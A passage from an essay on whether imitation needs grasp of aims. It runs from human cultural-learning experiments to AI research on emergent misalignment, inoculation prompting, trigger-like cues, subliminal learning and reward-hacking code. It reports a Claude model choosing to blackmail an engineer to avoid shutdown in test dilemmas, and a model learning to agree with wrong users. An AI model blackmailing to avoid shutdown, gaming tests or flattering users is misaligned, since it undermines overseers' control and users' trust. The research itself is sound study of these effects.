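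The Lille experiment tested the effect of theories more directly by letting students in another 14 chains pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as wheels in the other chains. Many of the theories mentioned only one of the two factors that affect speed. Students who inherited such a theory did better on questions about that factor but worse on questions about the other, and mostly tried arrangements that fitted the theory.

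All three experiments leave out much of what happens when someone learns a craft. Participants chose the positions on a computer, and Högberg and colleagues say that some did not notice the real wheel at first. Participants also saw only arrangements and speeds, never another person working, so they were copying designs rather than imitating behaviour.

### Knowing an aim without knowing a cause

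The experimenters told everyone in the wheel experiments what the wheel was supposed to do. Even if the students in Lille learned nothing about why some wheels were faster, they always knew the aim, so their ignorance of causes does not show whether someone can learn a skill without knowing its aim. The cassava example has the same limitation, because a cook may know nothing about cyanide and still know that the work makes the root fit to eat.

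People often know what a procedure is for without knowing why it works. Someone who takes an antibiotic usually wants to clear an infection but may not know how the drug kills bacteria.

Deutsch requires something in between, since his learner must know what each part of the behaviour contributes. The late steps in preparing cassava count against this requirement if cooks can't say what those steps add. Deutsch could reply that a cook who keeps a step has at least guessed that it helps make the food safe. But she could make that guess about any step she always sees others perform, so it would not tell her which steps to keep or add anything to the pattern she had already observed.

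The evidence from people is therefore stronger that a learner need not understand every step than that a learner need not know what the whole procedure is for. On Byrne's copying view, neither is necessary. Of these cases, the bees offer the best evidence that a learner need not know the purpose, because they probably have no idea of a demonstrator's aim. But their task was the simplest, and even they had already learned that the yellow target under the lid meant sugar.

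### When the usual materials run out

O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, reply to Henrich and Derex that copying without understanding works only while conditions stay the same. They imagine an apprentice watching adults wrap sinew round an arrow just below its stone tip. The sinew seems to be there to hold the tip on, but its main purpose is to stop the shaft from splitting when the arrow hits something. The apprentice later moves to a place where there is no sinew. If she thinks it was there to hold the tip, she may use a copper ring instead, and the shaft will split on the first impact. If she knows the real reason, she will choose something that reinforces the shaft, such as a cloth wrap.

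Reasons can also help a learner choose between methods that all seem to work. Several people may tie up their canoes with different knots, and only a storm would show which ones hold. If one owner can explain why one knot resists the pull of the tide but comes undone with a tug, a learner can choose it without risking a canoe.

These cases are imagined, but the reasoning is sound as long as the learner's explanation is correct. An apprentice with no theory about the sinew might look for whatever resembled it most and so wrap the shaft in cloth. She would do better than the apprentice who thought the sinew held the tip. The mother in Henrich's example also goes wrong because of an explanation, since she takes the bitter taste as a sign of whether the cassava is safe and stops too early. A cook who copied every step would protect her family better, but she would not know which steps she could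 safely change when preparing a different root.

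## Whether large AI models trained on human behaviour represent its aims

Researchers can ask a language model what a demonstrator wants, which they cannot do with a bee, and they can record the model's internal activity while it answers. They can therefore study separately whether the model answers questions about aims correctly, whether it represents those aims, and whether its outputs depend on that representation.

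A model may do well on one of these and badly on another. When asked why the elder is rubbing a stick along a groove, it might output "to make a fire" because many survival manuals mention rubbing sticks and fire together, without representing anyone's aim.

### Questions about what people know and will do

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass a test of whether young children can infer what others think. In one story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so the right answer is that she believes it contains chocolate. In the version published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of 40 such tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski suggested that the ability might be a by-product of learning language. Soon after the 2023 report, another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, made small changes to the stories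 that should have changed the answers. In one, the bag was transparent, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that the woman would believe the label.

Later researchers wrote stories with questions that were harder to answer from memory. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ExploreToM, a program that searches for difficult stories about who believes what. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance on them. Training on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, so these models can learn the task, but their original training had not taught it reliably. The extra training may have taught them more about this type of story than about people.

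To predict what someone will do, a model has to combine a belief with an aim. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found that many models did this badly. They tested the models on 1,147 two-sentence stories, such as one in which a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips and Mary carries it to the cashier. The models had to say whether Mary knew about the mould, whether she would pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. GPT-4o-mini was right 93 per cent of the time on the first question, 41 per cent on the second and 22 per cent on the third. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so on the last two questions the model usually answered as if the characters knew what only the reader had been told.

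Larger models, including GPT-5, scored over 95 per cent on questions about what characters knew, but their scores fell by at least 30 per cent on questions about what characters would do. o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, predicted actions best, scoring 84 per cent. The characters have ordinary aims, such as not buying mouldy food, so the models' errors probably don't come from ignorance of those aims. The models apparently had the right information about the characters but often failed to use it. GPT-5 came out in 2025, and newer models may have closed some of the gap.

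Pictures and videos can test models on scenes that nobody has described in words. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a benchmark of 522 questions about images and short clips, which the AI company built with Scale AI. One photograph shows people around an aircraft, and the question is whether they are visitors or crew. The open access panels indicate that they are crew, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash had three tries each and took them for visitors every time. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every point that human markers have specified. People scored 93.1 per cent overall, and GPT-6 Astra, the best model evaluated, scored 53.6 per cent. These scores cover four categories, only one of which is about intent, attention and belonging.

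| Category | People | GPT-6 Astra | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened before or happens next | 97.0% | 58.2% | 38.8 |
| Physical and spatial logic | 94.9% | 53.6% | 41.3 |
| Social understanding | 89.1% | 46.1% | 43.0 |
| Patterns and rules implied by a scene | 89.2% | 55.6% | 33.6 |

The model did worst on social questions, but people also did slightly worse on these than on the others. The model's shortfall was almost as large on questions about space, which suggests that much of its difficulty lies in reading pictures rather than in understanding aims. Clark (2026) reports in his newsletter, *Import AI 476*, that 21 per cent of failures came from missing a decisive detail and 20 per cent from misidentifying an object, person or role. A model that overlooks the open panels cannot tell why the people are there. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found a similar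 weakness in *Humanity's First Exam*, which used a different set of simple questions, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, finds the scores impressive because many people had expected visual reasoning to need a different kind of system. The scores are also rising quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 22.4 per cent on the social questions, and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 34.8 per cent.

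Current models can work out some goals that nobody has explained to them. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, players have to explore to find the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 99.9 per cent when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. But the model learned the goals by playing the games itself, whereas a novice watching the elder has to infer the elder's goal from the elder's actions.

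### Goals inside a model trained only to predict

The best evidence on internal representations comes from much smaller models. A team at Google, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained neural networks on records of agents that moved around a grid or controlled a simulated four-legged robot. Each agent had to visit certain coloured places in a certain order while avoiding walls and ignoring other colours. The records contained what the agent saw and did, but no rewards and no mention of where it was going. Training minimised

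−Σ [log p(action | what the agent has seen) + λ log p(next observation | what the agent has seen)]

The first term is the usual behavioural cloning loss. The second, weighted by λ, rewards the network for predicting what the agent will see next, so training also pushes the network to learn what actions lead to.

Kobayashi and colleagues then found that a simple linear formula could read the agent's current subgoal, meaning the coloured place or places it was heading for, from the internal state of the grid-world network. As the agent took more steps, and so gave more evidence of where it was heading, the formula put more probability on the correct subgoal. The formula was fitted to labelled examples, but the network had never received any labels.

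To find out whether such information could guide behaviour, they kept the networks fixed and added a small controller for each subgoal. If e is the network's internal state partway through its calculations, the controller for subgoal g changes it to

e + U_g e

where U_g is a table of numbers learned for that subgoal. With a controller switched on, a network that had only predicted other agents' actions produced actions that led to the chosen place. Switching several controllers on in turn solved most tasks that were longer than any in the training data and put the subgoals in new orders.

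The networks had learned something about how movements bring an agent to a particular colour, not just a label for a fixed routine. The walls and colours were in different places from one task to another, so a stored list of movements would often have led into a wall. What the networks learned is close to Deutsch's requirement that a learner know what each step contributes.

The researchers supplied the labels for these controllers, and the controllers' training data came from more competent agents, so some of the success may come from the additional training. In a further experiment, they removed the labels and let a second network learn which controllers to apply and when to switch between them. This network tended to keep one controller on for many steps and switch when the agent moved to a new subgoal.

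These experiments are better evidence for the prediction view than tests of chatbots in two ways, because the networks learned from scratch, so they can't have picked up the idea of a purpose from human writing, and because their original training involved no reward. But their world was very simple, and every subgoal they could pursue had appeared in the demonstrations. Deutsch could still say that combining known destinations is very different from guessing a purpose the learner has never encountered.

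### Information that a model has but doesn't use

The evidence from large language models is closer to human subject matter but less clear. Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang reported in 2024 that they could read from a model's internal state whether a character in a story held a true or false belief, and that changing this state changed the model's answers about beliefs. Their result meets the same two requirements as Andreas's experiment with the invented encyclopedia, though a belief is again easier to track than an aim.

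More recent experiments have looked at how a language model handles a goal of its own. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on a grid. From the model's internal state, they recovered a rough map of the grid, including the goal's approximate position, and some of the moves the model was about to make.

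They also tested whether the model understood what a key was for. When a locked door blocked the route, the model picked up the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. This looks a little like over-imitation. Keys are nearly always worth having in the text that such models learn from, so a model that relied on this association would sometimes collect a key it did not need. In most attempts, though, it left the key alone and so did not act on this association.

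Some of the same researchers then tested whether the model acts on what it represents. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,194 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B on a similar grid. They could tell whether the model was carrying the key from its internal state before it began to reason, with 100 per cent accuracy on positions held back for testing. Yet the model often chose worse actions than its own information supported. In three failures they describe, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way but walked into it anyway.

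Okcu and colleagues measured this gap by estimating how much the model valued each position, then comparing the action it chose with the best action given what it seemed to believe. The gap was 0.47 when the model had to act at once and 0.27 after it reasoned. Reasoning therefore made its actions more consistent with its information, although its location became harder to read. When the researchers replaced the model's written reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, its choice followed the replacement, but editing its internal state gave them little control.

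This doesn't prove that the internal information doesn't affect behaviour, because the editing may have changed the wrong part of the network. Kobayashi and colleagues could read subgoals from the middle of the network through to its last layers, but they could steer behaviour best from the middle. A researcher who edited only the last layers might wrongly conclude that the network didn't use its representation of the goal.

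### Chess models that beat the players they copied

A model trained to imitate people can outperform them, which we might not expect if it copied them without grasping their aims. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the text of online chess games, without giving them the rules or showing them a board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500.

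The explanation is a kind of majority vote. Suppose three players each choose the best move in a position 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise make a blunder that neither of the others makes. Averaged over the three, the best move has a probability of 40 per cent and each blunder has 20 per cent. A model that picks moves with those probabilities is no better than the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds generally when every player is equally likely to have supplied each move. But a model that always picks the most probable move plays the best one every time. The chess models improved on their demonstrators only when the researchers set them to favour the most probable moves.

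Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Favouring probable moves raised the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' choices are more alike, which leaves fewer individual errors to cancel out.

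A novice could benefit in the same way from watching ten elders who each have a different bad habit. By keeping only what most of them do, the novice would get a better method than any one elder uses. Byrne's parsing does almost exactly this, and it involves no thought about fire. The chess result therefore shows that an imitator can improve on the behaviour it copies without understanding what that behaviour was for.

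A majority vote can't remove a mistake that most players make. If nearly every weak player takes a poisoned pawn, the model will take it too, whereas a player who is trying to win and looks a few moves ahead may see the trap. Zhang and colleagues accept that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not.

The models may nonetheless contain information about the players. Knowing that a player is weak helps to predict their blunders. Adam Karvonen reported in 2024 that a similar chess model had an internal estimate of the players' skill, and that raising this estimate could make the model win up to 2.6 times as often. That result supports the prediction view more directly than the ratings do, because the model had learned something about the players and its own moves depended on it. However, skill is not an aim, and nearly all the players had the same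 aim of winning.

### Copying the style without the ability

In The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on the answers of ChatGPT, which was much more capable. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the resulting models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong.

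The small models may have lacked knowledge rather than missed the point of answering a question. An answer that names the capital of a country shows the format of a good answer and one fact, but not all the other facts the teacher could have named. A student who understood that answers should be true would still have to guess the rest. The experiment does show that observers can mistake a copied manner for a copied skill, which is a reason to distrust impressions of what any imitator understands.

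Other experiments altered the demonstrations. A reasoning trace is the working a model writes before its final answer, and developers often train one model on another's traces. In 2025 Dacheng Li and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 long traces and greatly improved its mathematics. Using traces that ended in wrong answers instead of correct ones reduced accuracy by only 3.2 per cent. Deleting steps or shuffling their order reduced it much more. Presumably the model had already learned a lot of mathematics, and learned from the traces when to check its work, go back and try another approach. If so, it copied the organisation of the behaviour and supplied the details itself, as Byrne says gorillas do.

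Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues went further that year by training small models from scratch to find routes through mazes. The demonstrations included the steps taken by a standard search program. In one version, the researchers paired each maze with the steps for a different maze but kept the correct route at the end. Models trained on these mismatched examples did about as well as those trained on proper ones, and sometimes better on new kinds of maze.

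These models can't have learned by understanding how each step of the working helped to solve the maze, because the steps didn't help. Producing more text before the answer may just have let them do more computation. Either way, a model's working can improve its performance without meaning what it appears to mean, so working that mentions a goal is weak evidence that the model is using that goal. The experiment doesn't show that models never use the content of their reasoning, and Okcu and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's choices followed the reasoning they gave it.

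### Gopnik and Sutton on copying and discovery

The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that language models pass on what people already know, while children try to find out what is true. In a 2023 paper with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, she described a test in which someone has to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot, which has a round base. Children and adults usually chose the teapot. The language models of the time were good at identifying which objects go together, but less reliable than people at finding new uses for them.

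In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Gopnik calls large AI models "cultural technologies", like writing, libraries and search engines, which give people access to what others have created. She doesn't think of them as agents. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) returns to this contrast with three stories, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. The golem is a clay figure that comes to life and escapes its maker's control. The John Templeton Foundation reports that Gopnik considers this the wrong story about current systems. In the folk tale of stone soup, travellers boil a stone and persuade villagers to add the real ingredients. Gopnik compares the villagers to the people who supply AI systems with text, feedback and questions.

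Even if she is right that models have no aims of their own, they may still represent other people's, as Andreas points out. A library is also a poor comparison in one respect, because it contains many descriptions of what people want but can't use them to predict what someone will do in a new situation.

In June 2026 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that supervised training cannot yield discovery. Supervised training adjusts a model to match examples, so a better move than the recorded one would count as an error. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a system according to the results of its actions, so the system can learn a move that nobody has demonstrated.

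Sutton had made related points in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next word gives a model no goal in the outside world, and that infants learn mainly by trying things rather than by imitating. Patel replied that children learn a great deal from their culture, and that training on human text gives a model the starting point it needs to learn from reward.

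The chess models are evidence against the strongest version of Sutton's claim. Supervised training produced a player better than any it had copied, although only by removing errors. His claim is more plausible for ideas that no demonstrator had, since a vote among the demonstrators will not produce them.

### Why new proofs don't settle the question

AI systems now make discoveries. In a November 2026 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. The problem had been open since the late 1970s and concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Calculating the determinant takes a manageable number of additions and multiplications even when the table is large. The proofs show that the number needed for the permanent must grow faster than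 any fixed power of the table's size.

Nobody had demonstrated such a proof before, so the systems can't have copied it whole. This is a serious problem for Deutsch's 2019 claim that no program has any idea what it is doing, and for the view that AI can only pass on what people know. It is much weaker evidence about whether imitation requires understanding.

After learning to predict text by imitation, the most capable language models are also trained with reinforcement learning. In mathematics, a program can check each proof and supply the reward. Keeping successful attempts and discarding failed ones corrects the model in a way that observation alone cannot. Sutton can therefore accept the proofs as examples of what reward makes possible. A supporter of Deutsch could point out that proposing a proof and letting a checker reject it looks rather like guessing and criticism.

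Reward can also produce great skill without imitation. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Reward training can produce internal plans too. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from reward, and found representations of where the agent planned to go and where it planned to push the boxes. Editing these representations made the agent follow a different route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 per cent for random edits. So if a chatbot contains goals that guide its behaviour, they may come from its reward training rather than from the human behaviour it learned to predict.

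Prediction training on human text and reinforcement learning are hard to separate because the second builds on the first. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so it can improve a model that already solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, but not one that would succeed only once in 10^30. Kobayashi and colleagues saw this on a small scale, using tasks that gave a reward only for reaching every subgoal in order. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because it varied one small action at a time. When the system could instead choose among controllers it had learned by predicting other agents' behaviour, it could try whole subgoals at once, and it learned from reward how to combine them to solve the tasks.

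Another problem is that language models learn from writing that explains actions as well as describing them. A manual may state that the groove collects hot dust, and a model could learn this from the sentence without inferring anything from how people make fires. Even a chatbot that had never received a reward would therefore be an imperfect test of whether copying behaviour is enough to reveal its purpose. The chess models and the networks of Kobayashi and colleagues avoid both problems, but they involve behaviour far simpler than what people do.

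## What happens when the behaviour stays the same and the stated reason changes

The explanations in a language model's training text make it hard to tell what the model could work out from behaviour alone, but researchers can also use explanations in experiments. They train two copies of a model on the same answers, give each copy a different reason for them, and then test both on something unrelated. If the copies had learned only the answers, they would behave alike. Similarly, the adult in the head-touch experiment makes the same movement whether or not the blanket gives her a reason for it.

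Suppose the elder kicks earth over a neighbour's fire. One novice has heard the neighbour ask for this because the wind is rising, and another has heard nothing. Both can copy the kick, but the second may decide that the elder is the neighbour's enemy and go on to do something nobody demonstrated, such as hiding the neighbour's kindling.

### Unsafe code for no reason and for a class

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models, giving the finished models extra training on programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) mentions praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment,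 and the hostile or harmful answers misaligned. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

Betley and colleagues also trained two control groups, one on secure answers to the same requests and one on the same flawed answers, but with users asking for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither group became broadly hostile. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request for a class explains the flaws without implying that whoever wrote the answer had bad intentions.

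Bayesian updating shows why the stated reason could matter. Suppose 1 programmer in 100 is malicious, a malicious programmer leaves a serious flaw in half of all answers, and a well-meaning one does so in 1 per cent. One flawed answer raises the probability of malice from 1 to about 34 per cent, and a second raises it to about 96 per cent. If a teacher has asked for the flaw, both kinds of programmer will supply it, so the probability stays at 1 per cent.

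In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) later found that models trained on the classroom requests still wrote flawed code about as often as the others. Both groups had therefore learned the demonstrated behaviour but differed in what else they had learned. That difference is hard to explain if a model learns only which answer follows which kind of programming task.

But the inference, if it is one, can be badly wrong. Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These models became misaligned too, while models trained on popular tastes did not. Liking bad recorder music doesn't make someone malicious, so the models had either drawn a poor conclusion about the speaker or learned something other than a conclusion about intentions.

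### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Tan and colleagues turned the classroom result into a method called inoculation prompting. The developer puts an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training examples and leaves it out when people use the model. In one demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. Each example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without it, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

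They repeated this with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, using a neutral instruction in the test. The model answered in capitalised English 75 per cent of the time if its training examples had included the instruction about Spanish, and 2 per cent of the time if they had not. It had seen no such answers during this training. The stated reason accounted for the Spanish, so the model learned only the capitals as a general habit.

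The same method works on the unsafe code. When every training example began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", GPT-4.1 learned to write flawed code but gave far fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a later test on three 6.9-billion-parameter models, in which a strong instruction of this kind reduced misaligned answers from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent.

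A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tested the method in four settings, mostly with at least five training runs per condition. In one setting, Qwen-2-7B learned from programming answers that cheated by producing the expected result for one visible test. When the training requests asked for code that passes only that test, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct programs. In four of the five cases checked, instructions that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training also tended to prevent it better afterwards (correlations between 0.57 and 0.90). But small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

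Unlike the security class, none of these instructions makes the bad behaviour respectable. In a discussion of the method, *Inoculation prompting*, a project member writes that the instructions were originally meant to match the behaviour, so that the model would still be following them. The writer now thinks the instruction works by making the model behave worse than the training examples, so that training doesn't strengthen its bad tendencies.

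### A reason or only a cue

On a simpler reading, the stated reason in behavioural cloning is one more part of the recorded situation. The model may learn to be hostile whenever that reason, or something like it, is stated. A developer who removes the statement before testing would then see good behaviour, but only because the cue was missing.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this by mentioning a class again after training. They trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the flawed code with classroom requests, then asked eight questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. The models gave almost no misaligned answers. When the questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 per cent of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. If the classroom requests had prevented misalignment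 just by giving the flawed code a benign purpose, mentioning a class should not have produced misaligned answers.

However, with the classroom note, only 0.3 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. The original explanation could still be right for that model, which had shown one of the strongest effects.

An instruction can trigger a trained behaviour even when it forbids that behaviour. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from 90 answers to personal questions that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Models trained without an added instruction then gave their name as Hitler in 31 per cent of answers when the question used the same unusual format as in training. Most models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" rarely or never gave that name without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. The instruction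 "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the name back at substantial rates, though the rates varied a great deal between copies of the model.

The best way to separate a reason from a cue is to train with an instruction that explains nothing. Tan and colleagues tried a meaningless string of symbols and a paragraph that resembled a working instruction but didn't mention the flaws in the code. Neither prevented the misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in the programming language C#, worked much worse than relevant ones.

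An experiment with made-up associations supports the same conclusion. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German under the name Alice and in Spanish under the name Bob. They then trained it on German answers with the instruction "You are Alice", and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the same training made it speak German as Bob. The instruction was present both times, but it kept German from spreading to Bob only when the model had already learned that Alice speaks German. The effect of Alice's name was weaker in a version that used capital letters instead of German.

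Other researchers have had less clear results with irrelevant instructions. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* describes seven sets of experiments in which irrelevant sentences, such as facts about Venus, suppressed a trait only some of the time. In the experiment with unsafe code, one irrelevant instruction greatly reduced misalignment. Rewording the relevant instruction from one example to the next removed its benefit, which would be surprising if the model responded only to the instruction's meaning. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

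*Inoculation prompting hides misalignment rather than removing it* compares the two kinds of instruction on Qwen2.5-14B, trained on bad medical advice. The table's second column gives the share of misaligned answers to 41 questions unrelated to medicine. The last two columns come from eight questions, with 1,000 answers to each.

| Instruction during training | Misaligned without it | With it restored | Model with no extra training, same instruction |
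|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | – | – |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | 3.6% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| 2,500 rewordings of that sentence | 16.7% | – | – |
| Three neutral facts | 14.3% | 22.6% | 0.2% |

The neutral facts, such as one about mosquitoes in Iceland, explain nothing about medical advice, yet they removed more than half of the misalignment. Neutral facts also became a trigger for misaligned answers. Four that the model had never seen in training, including one about the Sahara, each brought such answers back at rates between 17 and 24 per cent, but an instruction to use complete sentences did not. The sentence about malice has the same effect on a model that never saw the bad advice, so training does not appear to have made it a trigger.

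The sentence about malice worked better than the facts, but it was the same in every example, while there were three different facts. 2,500 rewordings of the sentence with the same meaning did no better than the facts. In this model, much of the benefit seems to come from repeating one sentence rather than from its meaning. These results come from one author and one fairly small model.

A cue can work without repeating the training instruction exactly. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that an instruction brings back more of the suppressed behaviour if the model's internal state while reading it is close to its state under the training instruction. Similarity between these states predicted the effect better than similarity between the texts. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training instructions contained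 an invented word whose meaning the model had learned earlier. Related phrases such as "quarantine mode" later increased misalignment even without that word.

Reasons and cues probably both contribute, in proportions that vary by model and dataset. But the cue reading explains only the timing of the bad behaviour, not its content. The models had been trained to write flawed code, yet when a class was mentioned, some of their responses expressed contempt for women. A link between a cue and the demonstrated answers would not produce that, so the models had still learned something broader than the answers.

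### Teaching the reasons as well as the actions

Developers can also put reasons into the answers themselves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to stop Anthropic's Claude models from doing harm in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model working as an agent in a company learns that an engineer is about to shut it down. It also learns of the engineer's affair and can use this to blackmail the engineer. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22 per cent of the time.

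They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did not take the harmful option. They then regenerated the answers with extra instructions encouraging the assistant to discuss its values, and deleted those instructions before training. In a third dataset, people described difficult ethical situations that they, not the assistant, faced, and the assistant gave them careful advice. The amounts of text are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

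| Training examples | Amount of text | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the test. It also led to better results on a broader automated check for bad behaviour. This suggests the model learned something from the advice that applies to its own choices, although in training it had only told other people what to do.

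The quality of the reasoning mattered more than the topic. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the model took the harmful option 19 per cent of the time.

This evidence is less clean than that from the classroom requests, because the answers changed too. A supporter of the copying view could say that the model also copied the habit of discussing ethics before acting, and that the discussion then steered the action. This is plausible, because GPT-OSS-20B's choices on the grid followed whatever reasoning it received. If so, the result would still be useful to a developer, but it would not show that the model had grasped why blackmail is wrong.

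Others have found that such training carries over less well. Writing for another team at Anthropic, Lindsey (December 2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results in the table, where the most obvious training barely helped. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training a model on documents about well-behaved AI gave much the same results in realistic tests as training it on documents about badly behaved AI, which is harder to reconcile with the table. Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about the constitution and admirable AI characters, and found that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The two companies used different models, documents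 and tests, and nobody has shown which difference matters.

### A preference that passes through numbers

A model can also pick up a trait from training examples that contain no reason for it and no visible sign of it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model to love a certain animal, then had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the animal and trained a second copy of the same model on the rest. The second copy often came to prefer the animal too, an effect they called subliminal learning.

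Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-4.1, with owls as the animal and about 30,000 examples. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 ways, ten times each. It named the owl in 25 per cent of answers, up from about 10 per cent before training.

No novice could work out that an elder loves owls by watching the elder count sticks. The transfer of a trait from teacher to student seems to depend on the two being alike internally. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that most of Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass a trait between different models failed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's instruction pushes its internal state in one direction, and that learning from the teacher's numbers pushes the student's state the same way. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the transfer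 to a common fine-tuning method that trains only a small number of added parameters.

What a student model picks up from its teacher is only partly an attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students represented unrelated images as closer to owls whether their teacher loved owls or hated them. But students of owl-lovers named the owl as their favourite in 9 per cent of answers, while students of owl-haters never did. Tan and colleagues could block the transfer with a training instruction about either loving or hating owls, but not with one about loving birds. The word "owl" seems to matter more than any reason for writing the numbers.

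These results show that a model can learn more than the visible behaviour without inferring an aim. They don't explain the effect of the classroom requests, because both groups of models learned from the same flawed answers, including any hidden pattern in them. But they make it risky to conclude that a model has understood a demonstrator just because its behaviour changes in unexpected places.

### Training AI on human examples

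A model can learn a bad aim from good examples. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which a user proposed a correct answer to a maths problem, and the assistant praised the user and then worked through the solution. Because the user was always right, the examples fitted "agree with correct answers" and "agree with the user" equally well, and the model learned to agree with users who were wrong. This error involves both causal confusion and the problem that many goals can fit the same behaviour. Telling the model during training that the user's answer was correct reduced the false agreement. Adding conversations in which the assistant corrects a mistaken user would rule out the bad aim more directly.

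Developers therefore have reason to record why people acted as they did, and to include cases where different aims lead to different actions. They also need to test models in situations that resemble the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model would have seemed safe in a test that used only ordinary questions, because it gave no misaligned answers to them. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

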